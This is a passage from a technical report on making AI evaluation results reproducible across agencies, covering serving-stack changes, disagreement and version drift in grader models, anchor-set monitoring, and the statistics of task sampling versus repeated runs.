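A dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 refers to a specific version, whereas a general name may start referring to a newer model at any time. Log-probability tracking found no change in that version between June and December 2025. But Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 also named a specific version, and that didn't prevent the switch. Using a fixed version also doesn't keep the rest of the serving stack from changing, as Anthropic's three bugs show.

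Two agencies can check that they have the same weights by comparing hashes, just as they can compare the digests of container images. A host can publish a hash too, but an outsider can't tell whether the server loaded those weights. Researchers are working on cryptographic proofs that an answer came from a particular model. According to Chauvin and colleagues, one method takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, and a much faster one still needs the provider's cooperation.

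The protocol should ask the host to state its precision, serving software, chat template, parsers, limits and filters. The agencies can test some of these claims. A question that needs a 40,000-token answer will expose a lower output limit, and a task that uses tools may expose a faulty parser. The agencies can't directly see the precision or the routing. They also have to rely on Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

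Besides testing in the same period, both agencies should use the same host and the same route to it. An agency that goes through a gateway such as OpenRouter should name the provider as well as the model.

Check prompts should cover the faults that one-token methods miss. A useful set would include a few near-tied prompts where the endpoint allows them, several tool calls, a long document and some problems with long answers. Both agencies should send the set before and after the main test and, if the test lasts several days, at intervals during it. They should mix these prompts with ordinary tasks, because a provider that recognized them could answer them from an unchanged copy of the model. If the agencies reach their grader model through an endpoint, they should send it check prompts too.

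A host may discover a fault only after the agencies have finished testing. Anthropic published its postmortem on September 17, six weeks after the first bug appeared, and gave the dates and affected models for each bug. The agencies can use the protocol to ask the host to report any fault that overlapped with the test, so that they can rerun the affected tasks before anyone acts on the score.

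## Grader models that disagree and change

Evaluators often need to score answers that a simple program can't mark, such as essays, research proposals or reports on a computer system's weaknesses. They can give these answers to a grader model, along with a rubric that lists the criteria for awarding points. The grader is also a language model, so its scores vary for many of the same reasons that the tested model's answers do.

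Two agencies marking identical answers can still get different scores if a grader scores an answer differently on a second run, if two graders disagree, or if one grader's version or prompt has changed. Sunkavalli (2026) measured all three effects in *LLM Judges as Raters*. Twelve graders each scored 977 Brazilian school essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

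| Source of variation in a score | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between the essays and their topics | 60.2% |
| Some graders are stricter than others | 16.7% |
| Graders disagree about particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
| The same grader scores the same essay again | 7.8% |

A single score typically fell about 43 points from the grader's own average for that essay. Over 977 essays, these errors mostly cancel, moving the overall average by about 1.4 points. Differences in strictness between graders, typically about 64 points, affect the whole set of essays, so averaging over more essays doesn't reduce them. If two agencies use different graders, these differences become a party offset.

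### Repeating one grader

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested how consistently graders repeat their choices when picking the better of two answers. At temperature 0, 16 graders had an average consistency of 0.94 on one benchmark and 0.91 on a harder one, where 1 means that a grader always repeats its choices.

Consistent graders can still be wrong. Qwen 3 8B had the highest consistency, 0.992, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so an unbiased grader would have chosen each position half the time. A protocol for comparing pairs should therefore require both orders.

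Taking a majority vote over several runs of one grader doesn't help much. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that errors in repeated votes had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 graders and about 0.7 for MiniMax graders. A correlation of 1 would mean that every vote repeats the same mistakes.

### How far graders disagree

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest of Sunkavalli's graders, scoring the essays 189 points below the human marks on average. Llama 3.3 70B was the most lenient, scoring them 30 points above. Evaluators who chose a grader by its correlation with human scores could easily miss this 219-point gap, because a constant difference doesn't affect correlation. All twelve graders had similar correlations, between 0.47 and 0.56.

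Trained people agree much more closely than grader models on how strict to be. Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays that two people had marked independently. The two people's average marks differed by about 1% of the scale, while the eleven grader models' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven graders will naturally spread further than two, but after allowing for that, the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people.

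Newer graders can disagree even more. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven graders marked student projects out of 100. On average, GPT-6 Sol scored the projects 48 points lower than the teaching assistants did, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them 6 points lower. The graders used a slightly different rubric from the assistants, which may explain some of the gap with the assistants but not the difference between the graders.

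A grader's strictness matters less when the same grader ranks several models. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), switching to a grader from another developer changed the level of the scores but not the models' ranking. The gap between two systems can still depend on the grader. *Evaluating Agent Skills for Version-Specific Plugin Migration* (2026) measured how much written instructions improved an AI agent's reports. On the same 64 reports, the improvement was 4.9 points with one grader, 6.1 with another and 10.6 with a third.

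Two agencies that compare a score with a threshold such as 60% need the score itself to be right, as well as the ranking. They can remove the disagreement between graders by using the same grader model or by having one agency score both sets of answers. Messing found that the choice of grader also adds variance in safety tests, so the agencies should agree on a grader before they test.

### Three ways a new version can differ

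In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied what happens when evaluators replace a grader with its next version. They used three pairs of open-weight models: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. Each grader scored the same frozen set of machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt and sampling settings. Zhang and Yang also fixed the weights, so no provider could change a grader during the study.

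Their model of a grader has three parts that can change:

score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

Each z is the grader's assessment of one criterion, such as soundness or novelty, and each w is that criterion's weight. The offset b raises or lowers every assessment, and the function g turns the total into a score on the scale.

Suppose a grader gives soundness and novelty equal weight. One proposal gets 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another gets 4 and 8, so both score 6. A new version can go wrong in three ways:

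| Failure class | What changes | New scores | What evaluators should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The offset b falls by 1 | 5 and 5 | Recalibrate |
| Order | Soundness now counts for 75% | 7 and 5 | Score all the answers again, or keep the old grader |
| Resolution | g flattens, so nearly everything gets the same score | 7 and 7 | Don't use the new grader |

A recalibration is a rule for converting one version's scores into the other's. After an origin change, adding 1 to every new score restores the old ones. After an order change, the rule would have to convert an old score of 6 into 7 for one proposal and 5 for the other, which is impossible because its only input is the score. After a resolution failure, strong and weak proposals both get 7, and no rule can recover the difference.

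Each of the three pairs of graders showed mainly one of these failures. The table gives the average change, in standard deviations (SD) of the scores, and the share of the top 30% of proposals that dropped out of that group under the new version.

| Version change | Average change | Top 30% replaced | Pairs of proposals with tied scores | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 18% | Origin |
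| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter (could be chance) | 39% | 26% | Order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 86% | Resolution |

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the scores the same value, which made them almost useless for choosing proposals. Of the original selection, 59% changed, not much less than the roughly 70% that would be replaced by picking 30% of proposals at random. An evaluator who checked only the average would have seen a more lenient grader and might have tried to correct for that.

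The version change caused only part of that 59%. Mistral's scores also varied a lot when Zhang and Yang ran a single version twice, and the new version added about 14 percentage points to the turnover. For Gemma, whose average hardly moved, the new version added 35 points.

Mistral Small 3.2 wrote specific comments on each proposal and listed more defects in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. It failed when it turned this assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in its scores, and the same model version still separated good answers from bad ones in a code review test. Evaluators therefore need to check a grader on their own task with the exact prompt they will use.

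Gemma's average score changed little between versions because large changes in opposite directions partly offset each other. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third. Raising or lowering every score by the same amount would widen the gap between versions for one of these groups.

Even Qwen's origin change moved individual proposals' scores by different amounts. A straight-line conversion fitted to 40 ordinary proposals typically removed about three quarters of the change in the average, but such a conversion explained less than 8% of the variation in those movements. Recalibration may therefore work for comparing two agencies' average scores but still give the wrong result for many individual answers.

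Sunkavalli found the same limitation at a pass mark of 600 points. In the whole set, 56% of essays passed under the human marks but failed under the strict grader Nova Lite. Correcting the grader's average with 100 human-scored essays reduced this share to 10%, but another 16% now passed despite failing under the human marks. The overall pass rate would be off by only about 6 points because most of these errors cancel, but 26% of the essays would still get the wrong result.

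### Version changes in hosted graders

Sunkavalli's preregistered audit included five version changes in graders on Amazon Bedrock. The last column shows agreement with the human marks, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

| Version change | Change in average score (out of 1,000) | Agreement before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
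| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

All five changes in strictness were too large to be due to chance. Sunkavalli had predicted that agreement with humans would stay the same, which would have made the changes hard to notice, but agreement changed measurably in every case except Llama. An agency that monitors agreement may therefore notice a new version, but it won't learn whether the grader has become stricter or more lenient, or by how much.

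Even within the Sonnet family, graders became more lenient and then much stricter, so the agencies can't predict the next change from the last. The graders ran on a hosted service, so changes in the serving software may have contributed.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) found even larger changes in November 2026, when hosted models reviewed submissions to a machine-learning conference. The share of papers rated acceptable was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6, on 183 randomly chosen papers. It was 53 points lower with Gemini 4 Hydrogen than with Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 60 papers. Repeating the reviews with a single version changed the verdict on at most five of about two dozen papers.

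A better prompt didn't close the gap between the two Opus versions. When Guo told both to accept roughly the top 30% of papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

Guo then tested whether the new version found more faults or gave lower scores for the same faults. With the scores removed, both versions rated the written reviews from each version without seeing the papers. Averaged over the two raters, the acceptance rate was 35 points lower for reviews by Opus 5.5 than for reviews by Opus 4.6. In a neutral rewrite, the Opus 5.5 reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model checked a sample of the weaknesses and found that the papers supported more than 80% of those from each version.

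Opus 5.5 may therefore be the more thorough reviewer. But two agencies that used different versions would still get different results, even if they tested identical answers.

A newer or larger grader isn't always more accurate. In their July 2026 audit, Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax as graders on answers that people had already judged. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on one benchmark and also helped on a second, but no other step in either family produced a clear gain. On a third benchmark, the smallest Qwen3 was 78% accurate and the largest 77%.

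The audit shows that upgrading a grader doesn't necessarily improve it. The other upgrades may still have done harm, because two graders can be equally accurate while making mistakes on different answers. Yang and colleagues recommend that evaluators save every raw response and record how their software handles unreadable ones. In one of their own experiments, the software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, and they couldn't tell how often this had happened because the records were missing.

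Editing the prompt can also make the same grader stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) told a grader to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average scores fell by up to 0.15 on one dataset and 0.23 on another. The protocol should specify the exact grader prompt as well as the grader model's version.

### Detecting a changed grader with an anchor set

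When scores fall during a test, the agencies need to know whether the model under test is doing worse or the grader has become stricter. Li distinguishes the two with an anchor set, a fixed set of answers with frozen human scores:

1. Before the test, people score a set of answers, and nobody changes the answers or the scores afterward.
2. The grader scores the whole set once. The average difference between its scores and the human scores is the baseline.
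3. During the test, the grader rescores one randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, for example after every five ordinary answers.
4. A statistical test checks whether the difference from the human scores has moved away from the baseline.

If the model under test gets worse, its new answers change but the anchors stay the same. Only a change in the grader, including its prompt or serving software, can move the anchor scores away from the baseline.

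#### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

A common way to monitor a grader is to use a z-test to check whether the average of its most recent scores differs from the baseline by more than chance would explain. At the usual 5% level, a single test gives a false alarm about one time in 20. Repeating the test after every new score makes at least one false alarm much more likely. In Li's simulations of a grader that never changed, this procedure gave a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

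Li's own test works like a series of bets and remains valid however often the evaluators look at it. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the grader has become stricter. After each anchor,

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (baseline − latest difference))

where λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the score. The test rescales the differences to run from 0 to 1. If the grader hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the gambler can't expect to gain. The chance that someone making fair bets will ever turn $1 into $100 is at most 1%, even if the game never ends.

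Li's main dataset has five scoring criteria, and for each criterion one gambler bets on a stricter grader and another on a more lenient one. An alarm occurs when any of the ten gamblers reaches $100, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10%. In practice, false alarms occurred in 2 of 60 runs.

Suppose the grader becomes 0.1 stricter on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.05 after rescaling. With λ = 1 and no random variation, the gambler's wealth grows 5% with each anchor and reaches $100 after 95 anchors.

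#### What the test can detect

Li replaced the grader Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a series of 1,200 answers. This raised the average scores by at most 0.07. Detection depended heavily on the number of anchors and how often the grader rescored them:

| Anchors | How often the grader rescored one | Detected, main dataset | Detected, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every 20 answers | 7% | 7% |
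| 150 | Every 8 answers | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | Every 5 answers | 100% | 83% |

Even with 200 anchors, the alarm typically came about 500 answers after the change. In a test with 1,000 attempts, half the scores could come from the changed grader before anyone noticed. The agencies should save all the answers so they can rescore them.

Detecting a change in the grader is easier than deciding what caused a fall in scores. A stricter grader also lowers the scores of ordinary answers, so a separate test on those answers may raise an alarm before the test on the anchors does. Li's rule then allows up to 300 more answers and attributes the alarm to the grader if the anchor test also raises one in that time. The rule correctly identified the stricter grader in 110 of 120 runs and attributed the alarm to the model under test in the other ten. The model had also become worse in half of the 120 runs.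 The rule still attributes the alarm to the grader in such cases, because evaluators can't trust the ordinary scores until they have dealt with the change in the grader.

The agencies can use a simpler check if they know when a version changed, or if they only need to compare the start and end of a test. They can score the same anchors both times and run one statistical test on the differences. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

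#### Choosing the anchors

An anchor set can give a misleading estimate of how much a grader has changed. Zhang and Yang's 48 anchors included proposals chosen because they were clearly sound or clearly flawed. Gemma 4 was 0.30 SD stricter than Gemma 3 on these anchors but only 0.11 SD stricter on ordinary proposals. Anchors can also understate a change. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors and 0.73 SD stricter on ordinary proposals.

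Recalibrating with poorly chosen anchors can make the scores worse. Gemma 3 gave all the anchors between 6 and 8 points, too narrow a range to show how its scores related to Gemma 4's. A conversion fitted to 24 of these anchors increased the average gap on other proposals from 0.06 to 0.74 SD.

Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 scorings of anchors before evaluators adopt a new grader. Evaluators should first check whether more than half the scores have the same value, then whether the order has changed more than it does when one version runs twice. If the grader passes both checks but more than 10% of the answers cross the pass mark, they should recalibrate. Zhang and Yang chose these limits partly after seeing their data, so agencies should treat them as a starting point.

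The anchors should include ordinary answers from the full range the agencies expect. They can also become out of date. If people change their minds about what makes a good answer, the agencies need new human scores. An anchor set that covers many topics may not reveal a change that affects only one of them.

### What a protocol can remove

If both agencies have the grader's weights, they can eliminate variance from version changes by checking that their files match and keeping the prompt, serving software and sampling settings the same. With deterministic inference, the grader will also give a particular answer the same score each time.

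Two agencies that use the same grader will share its bias. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested whether graders ignore edits that shouldn't affect a verdict and react to edits that should. On a scale from 0 to 1, graders scored 0.945 on the first but only 0.319 on the second. Two agencies using such a grader could agree closely while missing the same errors. Human scores on an anchor set provide an outside check, to the extent that those scores are reliable.

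A fixed grader can also become less suitable as the models it scores improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained graders to pick the correct answer from a pair, using answers from older, weaker models. On mathematics problems, every grader was less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models.

Stronger models' mistakes may be harder to spot, which would explain part of the drop. But graders trained on the newer answers scored up to 7.6 points higher on the same test, so the age of the training data also mattered. Agencies should check a fixed grader against human scores on answers from each new generation of models. The study covered specially trained graders with 8 to 24 billion weights, so a large general-purpose model may become outdated more slowly.

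When the agencies replace a grader, they can rescore any earlier answers they saved with the new one and compare all the results on one scale. In Singh and colleagues' tests, graders trained on newer answers were about as accurate on the older answers as the graders they replaced.

The agencies have less control over a hosted grader. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider blocked access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones. The agencies should score the anchors with a second grader while the first is still available, so they can measure the difference between the two before they have to switch. As with any endpoint, both agencies should use the hosted grader in the same period.

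Where the task allows it, the agencies can mark answers with a program instead of a grader model. In a hacking test, for example, a program can check whether the agent found a secret code hidden on the target computer. Programs don't become stricter by themselves, but people update them. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes applying newer scoring code to 800 saved attempts at airline customer-service tasks. The result changed for 77 of them, and two models swapped places in the ranking.

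The same regrading command could also run without some of the tools the tasks needed. When tools were missing, it printed warnings but still produced scores, which were 59 to 82 points too low. A protocol should specify the exact version of the scoring code, and the agencies should test it on a few attempts with known results before scoring the rest.

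## Small task samples and repeated runs

Two agencies that have matched their prompts, containers, servers and graders can still get different scores, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If each agency has its own tasks, one set may also be easier than the other. Running each task more times reduces the variation between attempts, but only adding more tasks reduces the variation that comes from which tasks were chosen.

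### How tasks and runs add up

If a model solves a task with probability p, its pass-or-fail score on a single run has variance p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time and 0 for one it always solves. The run-to-run variance is the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks, and the task-sampling variance is the variance of p across tasks.

An agency that runs N tasks K times each makes two separate errors. Its N × K marks scatter around the success rates, and its N tasks may be easier or harder on average than the wider class they came from. The two errors are independent, so their variances add:

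variance of the score = (task-sampling variance) / N + (run-to-run variance) / (N × K)

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) derives this formula by treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. K appears only in the second term, so more runs can't reduce the first.

Suppose an agency runs 100 tasks five times each and the model scores 60%. Suppose also that the task-sampling variance is 0.14 and the run-to-run variance is 0.10. Task sampling then adds 0.14 / 100 = 0.0014 to the variance of the score, and run-to-run variation adds 0.10 / 500 = 0.0002. The square root of the score's variance is its standard error, the typical size of the error. The standard error is 1.4 points from the runs alone and 4.0 points in total.

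| Runs per task | Standard error from runs alone | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 points | 4.9 points |
| 5 | 1.4 points | 4.0 points |
| 20 | 0.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.7 points |

Going from five runs to 20 quadruples the cost of the test and lowers the total error by only 0.2 points.

An agency can easily get this calculation wrong by treating its 500 marks as independent results. That gives a standard error of 2.2 points, which is too large for the error from repeated runs alone and too small for the total error. Miller recommends averaging the marks within each task, then calculating the standard error from the spread of the 100 task averages.

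### Same tasks or separate tasks

When both agencies use the same 100 tasks, the task-sampling variance cancels from the gap between their scores. Only the run-to-run variance remains, once for each agency. Wang gets the same result by treating one model, run twice on the same questions, as a special case of comparing two models. If each agency has its own private tasks, the task-sampling variance stays in the gap:

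variance of the gap, shared tasks = 2 × (run-to-run variance) / (N × K)

variance of the gap, separate tasks = 2 × (task-sampling variance) / N + 2 × (run-to-run variance) / (N × K)

In the example, the standard error of the gap is 2.0 points with shared tasks and 5.7 points with separate ones. Suppose the agencies report 62% and 58%. With shared tasks, chance alone would produce a gap of at least four points about one time in 20, so the agencies have reason to look for a cause. With separate tasks, chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time.

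These figures assume that neither agency has a party offset and that both private sets are random samples of the same kind of task. If one agency's staff write harder tasks than the other's, the gap will be larger than the formula predicts, and adding more tasks from the same writers won't close it.

Sharing tasks doesn't make either score a better measure of the model's ability. Both agencies could report exactly 60% on the shared tasks, and the model's success rate on the wider class could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 68%. Separate tasks give a better estimate of ability because the two agencies together test the model on 200 different tasks. The average of their scores then has a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 3.9 for shared tasks.

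### Which accuracy the error bar describes

An agency should report the 1.4-point standard error if its threshold concerns benchmark accuracy on these 100 tasks, and the 4.0-point standard error if it concerns generalized accuracy on all similar tasks. Evaluators often report a single accuracy figure without saying which kind of accuracy they mean, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of its 2026 publication on statistical models.

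The standard error is usually calculated by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. NIST found that this gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy. The choice between these two measures can change a conclusion, since two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

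NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks and also analyzed the results with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. The intervals for generalized accuracy became narrower, but the method requires more assumptions about the data.

The same analysis separates the two kinds of variance. A group of models averaged about 83% on both word problems about simple tables and questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, a model's answers to the same question were more consistent than on the logic questions, but its success varied more from question to question. Extra questions would therefore help an agency more on the table problems, and extra runs would help more on the logic questions.

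### How large the two components are

The split between task variance and run variance differs a lot from test to test. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer-use tasks. The model fully solved 42 tasks in every run, two tasks in four of the five runs, and six in none. About 93% of the variance lies between tasks. The standard error is about 0.6 points from run variance alone and 4.6 in total, so more runs would barely reduce the total.

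Scores on other agent tests vary more between runs, as Bjarnason and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified. An agency can't assume that the split of variance on one benchmark will hold on another.

Without earlier data, an agency can start by assuming that the two components are equal. Wang found that the success rates of individual questions usually follow a particular U-shaped curve, with many near 0% or 100% and fewer in between, and this curve implies equal components. At a score of 60%, each would be 0.12, close to the 0.10 and 0.14 in the example.

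Wang also compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. Giving two different models the same questions cancels only part of the task-sampling variance, because a question may suit one model better than the other, but the reduction is still large. The table shows how far apart two typical models must score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the difference to be statistically significant.

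| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions, one answer each | 6 points | 11 points |
| Separate questions, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Same questions, one answer each | 4 points | 8 points |
| Same questions, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Comparing models on the same questions and averaging repeated answers work best together because each removes a different component of the variance. After pairing, run-to-run variance was usually the larger of the two components, so averaging could still remove much of the variance. The GPT-6 Astra result is consistent with this because it concerns a single model's score, where nothing cancels the differences between tasks. Wang's data all come from tests with right or wrong answers, and the analysis doesn't account for groups of related questions.

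Lowering the temperature can replace run-to-run variance with task-sampling variance. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that run-to-run variance was larger at temperature 0.8 and task-sampling variance was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions with success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At temperature 0, every rate becomes either 0% or 100%, which triples the task-sampling variance. The agency has then removed run-to-run variance, which it could have reduced by averaging repeated runs, but increased task-sampling variance, which repeated runs can't reduce.

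#### Estimating them from the marks

Each agency can estimate both components if it runs every task at least twice. It calculates the variance of the marks within each task and averages these variances to get the run-to-run variance. It then calculates the variance of the task averages. With five runs, this includes a fifth of the run-to-run variance, which the agency has to subtract to get the variance between tasks. In the example, the task averages have a variance of 0.16, and subtracting 0.10 / 5 leaves 0.14.

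The correction matters most when the task-sampling component is small. When Wang compared two models on MATH500 with five answers per question, omitting the correction made the estimate of that component wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

An agency could instead compare the total scores of its five runs, but five totals are too few to estimate the variance reliably. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, estimates based on the totals had about 500 times the variance of estimates based on the individual marks. The protocol should therefore require both agencies to save and exchange the mark for every attempt.

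### Related tasks count for less

The formulas assume independent tasks, but benchmark developers often write several tasks from one source. A reading test may have 15 questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get most of them wrong. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without allowing for such groups. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the one that assumed independence. On MGSM, which has the same 250 arithmetic problems in ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large.

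Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance. With m tasks from each source,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the results of two tasks from the same source. If ρ is 0, grouping does no harm. If ρ is 1, each source counts as a single task.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, analyzed real results from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that creates many versions of an arithmetic problem from each template. A small model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the correct score only 51% of the time.

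Grouping matters much less on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. Its ρ was typically about 0.03, compared with about 0.74 for the arithmetic templates. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only as much information as about 26 chosen at random. Taking five tasks from each of eight projects was slightly better than choosing 40 at random, because it kept the mix of projects more even.

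An agency can't measure the differences between sources of tasks if it has only one or two of them, but it can use earlier results to estimate their effect. When Qiu calculated an interval by resampling whole projects, the interval never contained the correct score for tests with 40 tasks from a single project. Using the public results of ten other systems, Qiu predicted the typical increase in spread to within 3% for tests with two or more projects, and three systems were nearly enough. The increase for a particular system could be well above or below the typical one.

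Suppose the agencies' 100 hacking tasks consist of five tasks on each of 20 computer systems, and ρ is 0.25. The design effect is 2, so the 100 tasks are worth 50 independent ones. The standard error of each agency's score rises from 4.0 to 5.7 points. The effect on the gap depends on what the agencies share:

| What the agencies share | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|
| The same tasks | 2.0 points |
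| The same 20 computer systems, but different tasks | 4.9 points |
| Neither | 8.0 points |

Agencies that want to keep their tasks private can therefore still reduce the gap by agreeing on the systems, or on how many tasks of each kind to write.

### Small samples and scores near zero

Evaluators usually turn a standard error into a 95% interval by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of different sizes to see how many results are enough. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true success rate 92.5% of the time instead of 95%, and less often with fewer questions.

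A shortfall of 2.5 points is fairly small, and the simulation included many models with success rates near 0% or 100%, where the bell curve fits worst. The usual interval is adequate for a score of 60% on 100 independent tasks. It fails when a model solves none of the tasks, because the estimated variance is then zero and the interval has no width, which implies that the model could never succeed.

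Agencies testing for dangerous skills may well see such scores. Suppose a model fails all 20 independent tasks, each run once. If its true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 13.9%, so the agency can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 14%.

More runs of the same 20 tasks hardly change this. If the model fails all 100 attempts in five runs, the agency can be confident that the model's success rate on these particular tasks is below 3%. But the model could still solve up to 14% of similar tasks every time, if none of those happened to be among the 20. A second agency that also finds no successes on the same tasks agrees perfectly with the first but adds no evidence about other tasks. If it finds no successes on 20 different tasks, the limit falls from 14% to about 7%.

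It takes about 60 independent tasks without a success to bring the upper limit on the success rate below 5%, and about 300 to bring it below 1%. The same arithmetic applies to reliability. METR (2026), which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task length to measure 99% reliability. The share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%, since a model can't reach 99% if 2% of the tasks are impossible.

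For small samples, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. Both stay between 0% and 100%, keep a sensible width when every task fails, and take a line or two of code with standard software. Both assume that tasks are independent. In simulations with small groups of related questions, Miller's correction also produced intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups worked at every sample size.

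### Paying for more tasks

If an agency can run 500 attempts and has plenty of tasks, it gets the lowest variance by using as many different tasks as possible. The table uses the same two variances as before and assumes the tasks are independent.

| Design | Standard error of one score | Gap, shared tasks | Gap, separate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 5 runs each | 4.0 points | 2.0 points | 5.7 points |
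| 250 tasks, 2 runs each | 2.8 points | 2.0 points | 3.9 points |
| 500 tasks, 1 run each | 2.2 points | 2.0 points | 3.1 points |

With shared tasks, the gap depends only on the total number of attempts, so the agencies lose nothing by replacing repeat runs with new tasks. Messing found a similar advantage on MMLU, where asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design that tried new questions first and then new prompts. Two runs per task is a good compromise because it still lets the agencies measure run-to-run variance.

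Getting enough tasks is difficult. Miller calculates that a benchmark needs about 970 independent questions to detect a three-point difference between two models 80% of the time, under assumptions that include no run-to-run variance. Few expert-made benchmarks are that large. Bowyer and colleagues cite an estimated cost of $2 million for CUAD, which has 510 legal contracts labeled by law students and checked by lawyers.

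Long agent tasks are especially scarce. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR uses these tasks to estimate the length of task that a model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval around this estimate fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR still considers these intervals very wide and warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

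Running only part of a benchmark can save an agency money, but a share of tasks that is large enough for one benchmark may be too small for another. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, used completed results to find out how much of a benchmark an evaluator must run to tell which of two systems would do better on the full benchmark. To be wrong in at most 5% of cases and undecided in at most 25%, the evaluator had to run 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, 25% on tau-bench and 90% on SWE-bench Verified.

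#### Secrecy

Sharing tasks also increases the risk that they leak. If a developer trains a model on leaked tasks, even by accident, both agencies' scores will be biased upward. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a program, announced in July 2026, that keeps its test data from model developers for this reason. METR has published only about 15% of its tasks.

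If secrecy means separate task sets, each agency would need 800 private tasks, with five runs per task, to bring the gap's standard error down to the 2.0 points they would get from 100 shared tasks. Secrecy can also be incomplete, because an agency that tests through an endpoint sends its tasks to the provider.

The agencies could share 50 tasks and keep another 50 private each. On the shared tasks alone, the gap between their scores has a standard error of 2.8 points, and each agency's own score still covers 100 tasks. A much higher score on the shared half would suggest that those tasks had leaked. But the difference between an agency's two halves has a standard error of 8 points, so this check would detect only a large leak.

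## Measuring the variation between parties

The error bars an agency gets from repeated runs leave out its party offset, which shows up only in a comparison with other parties.

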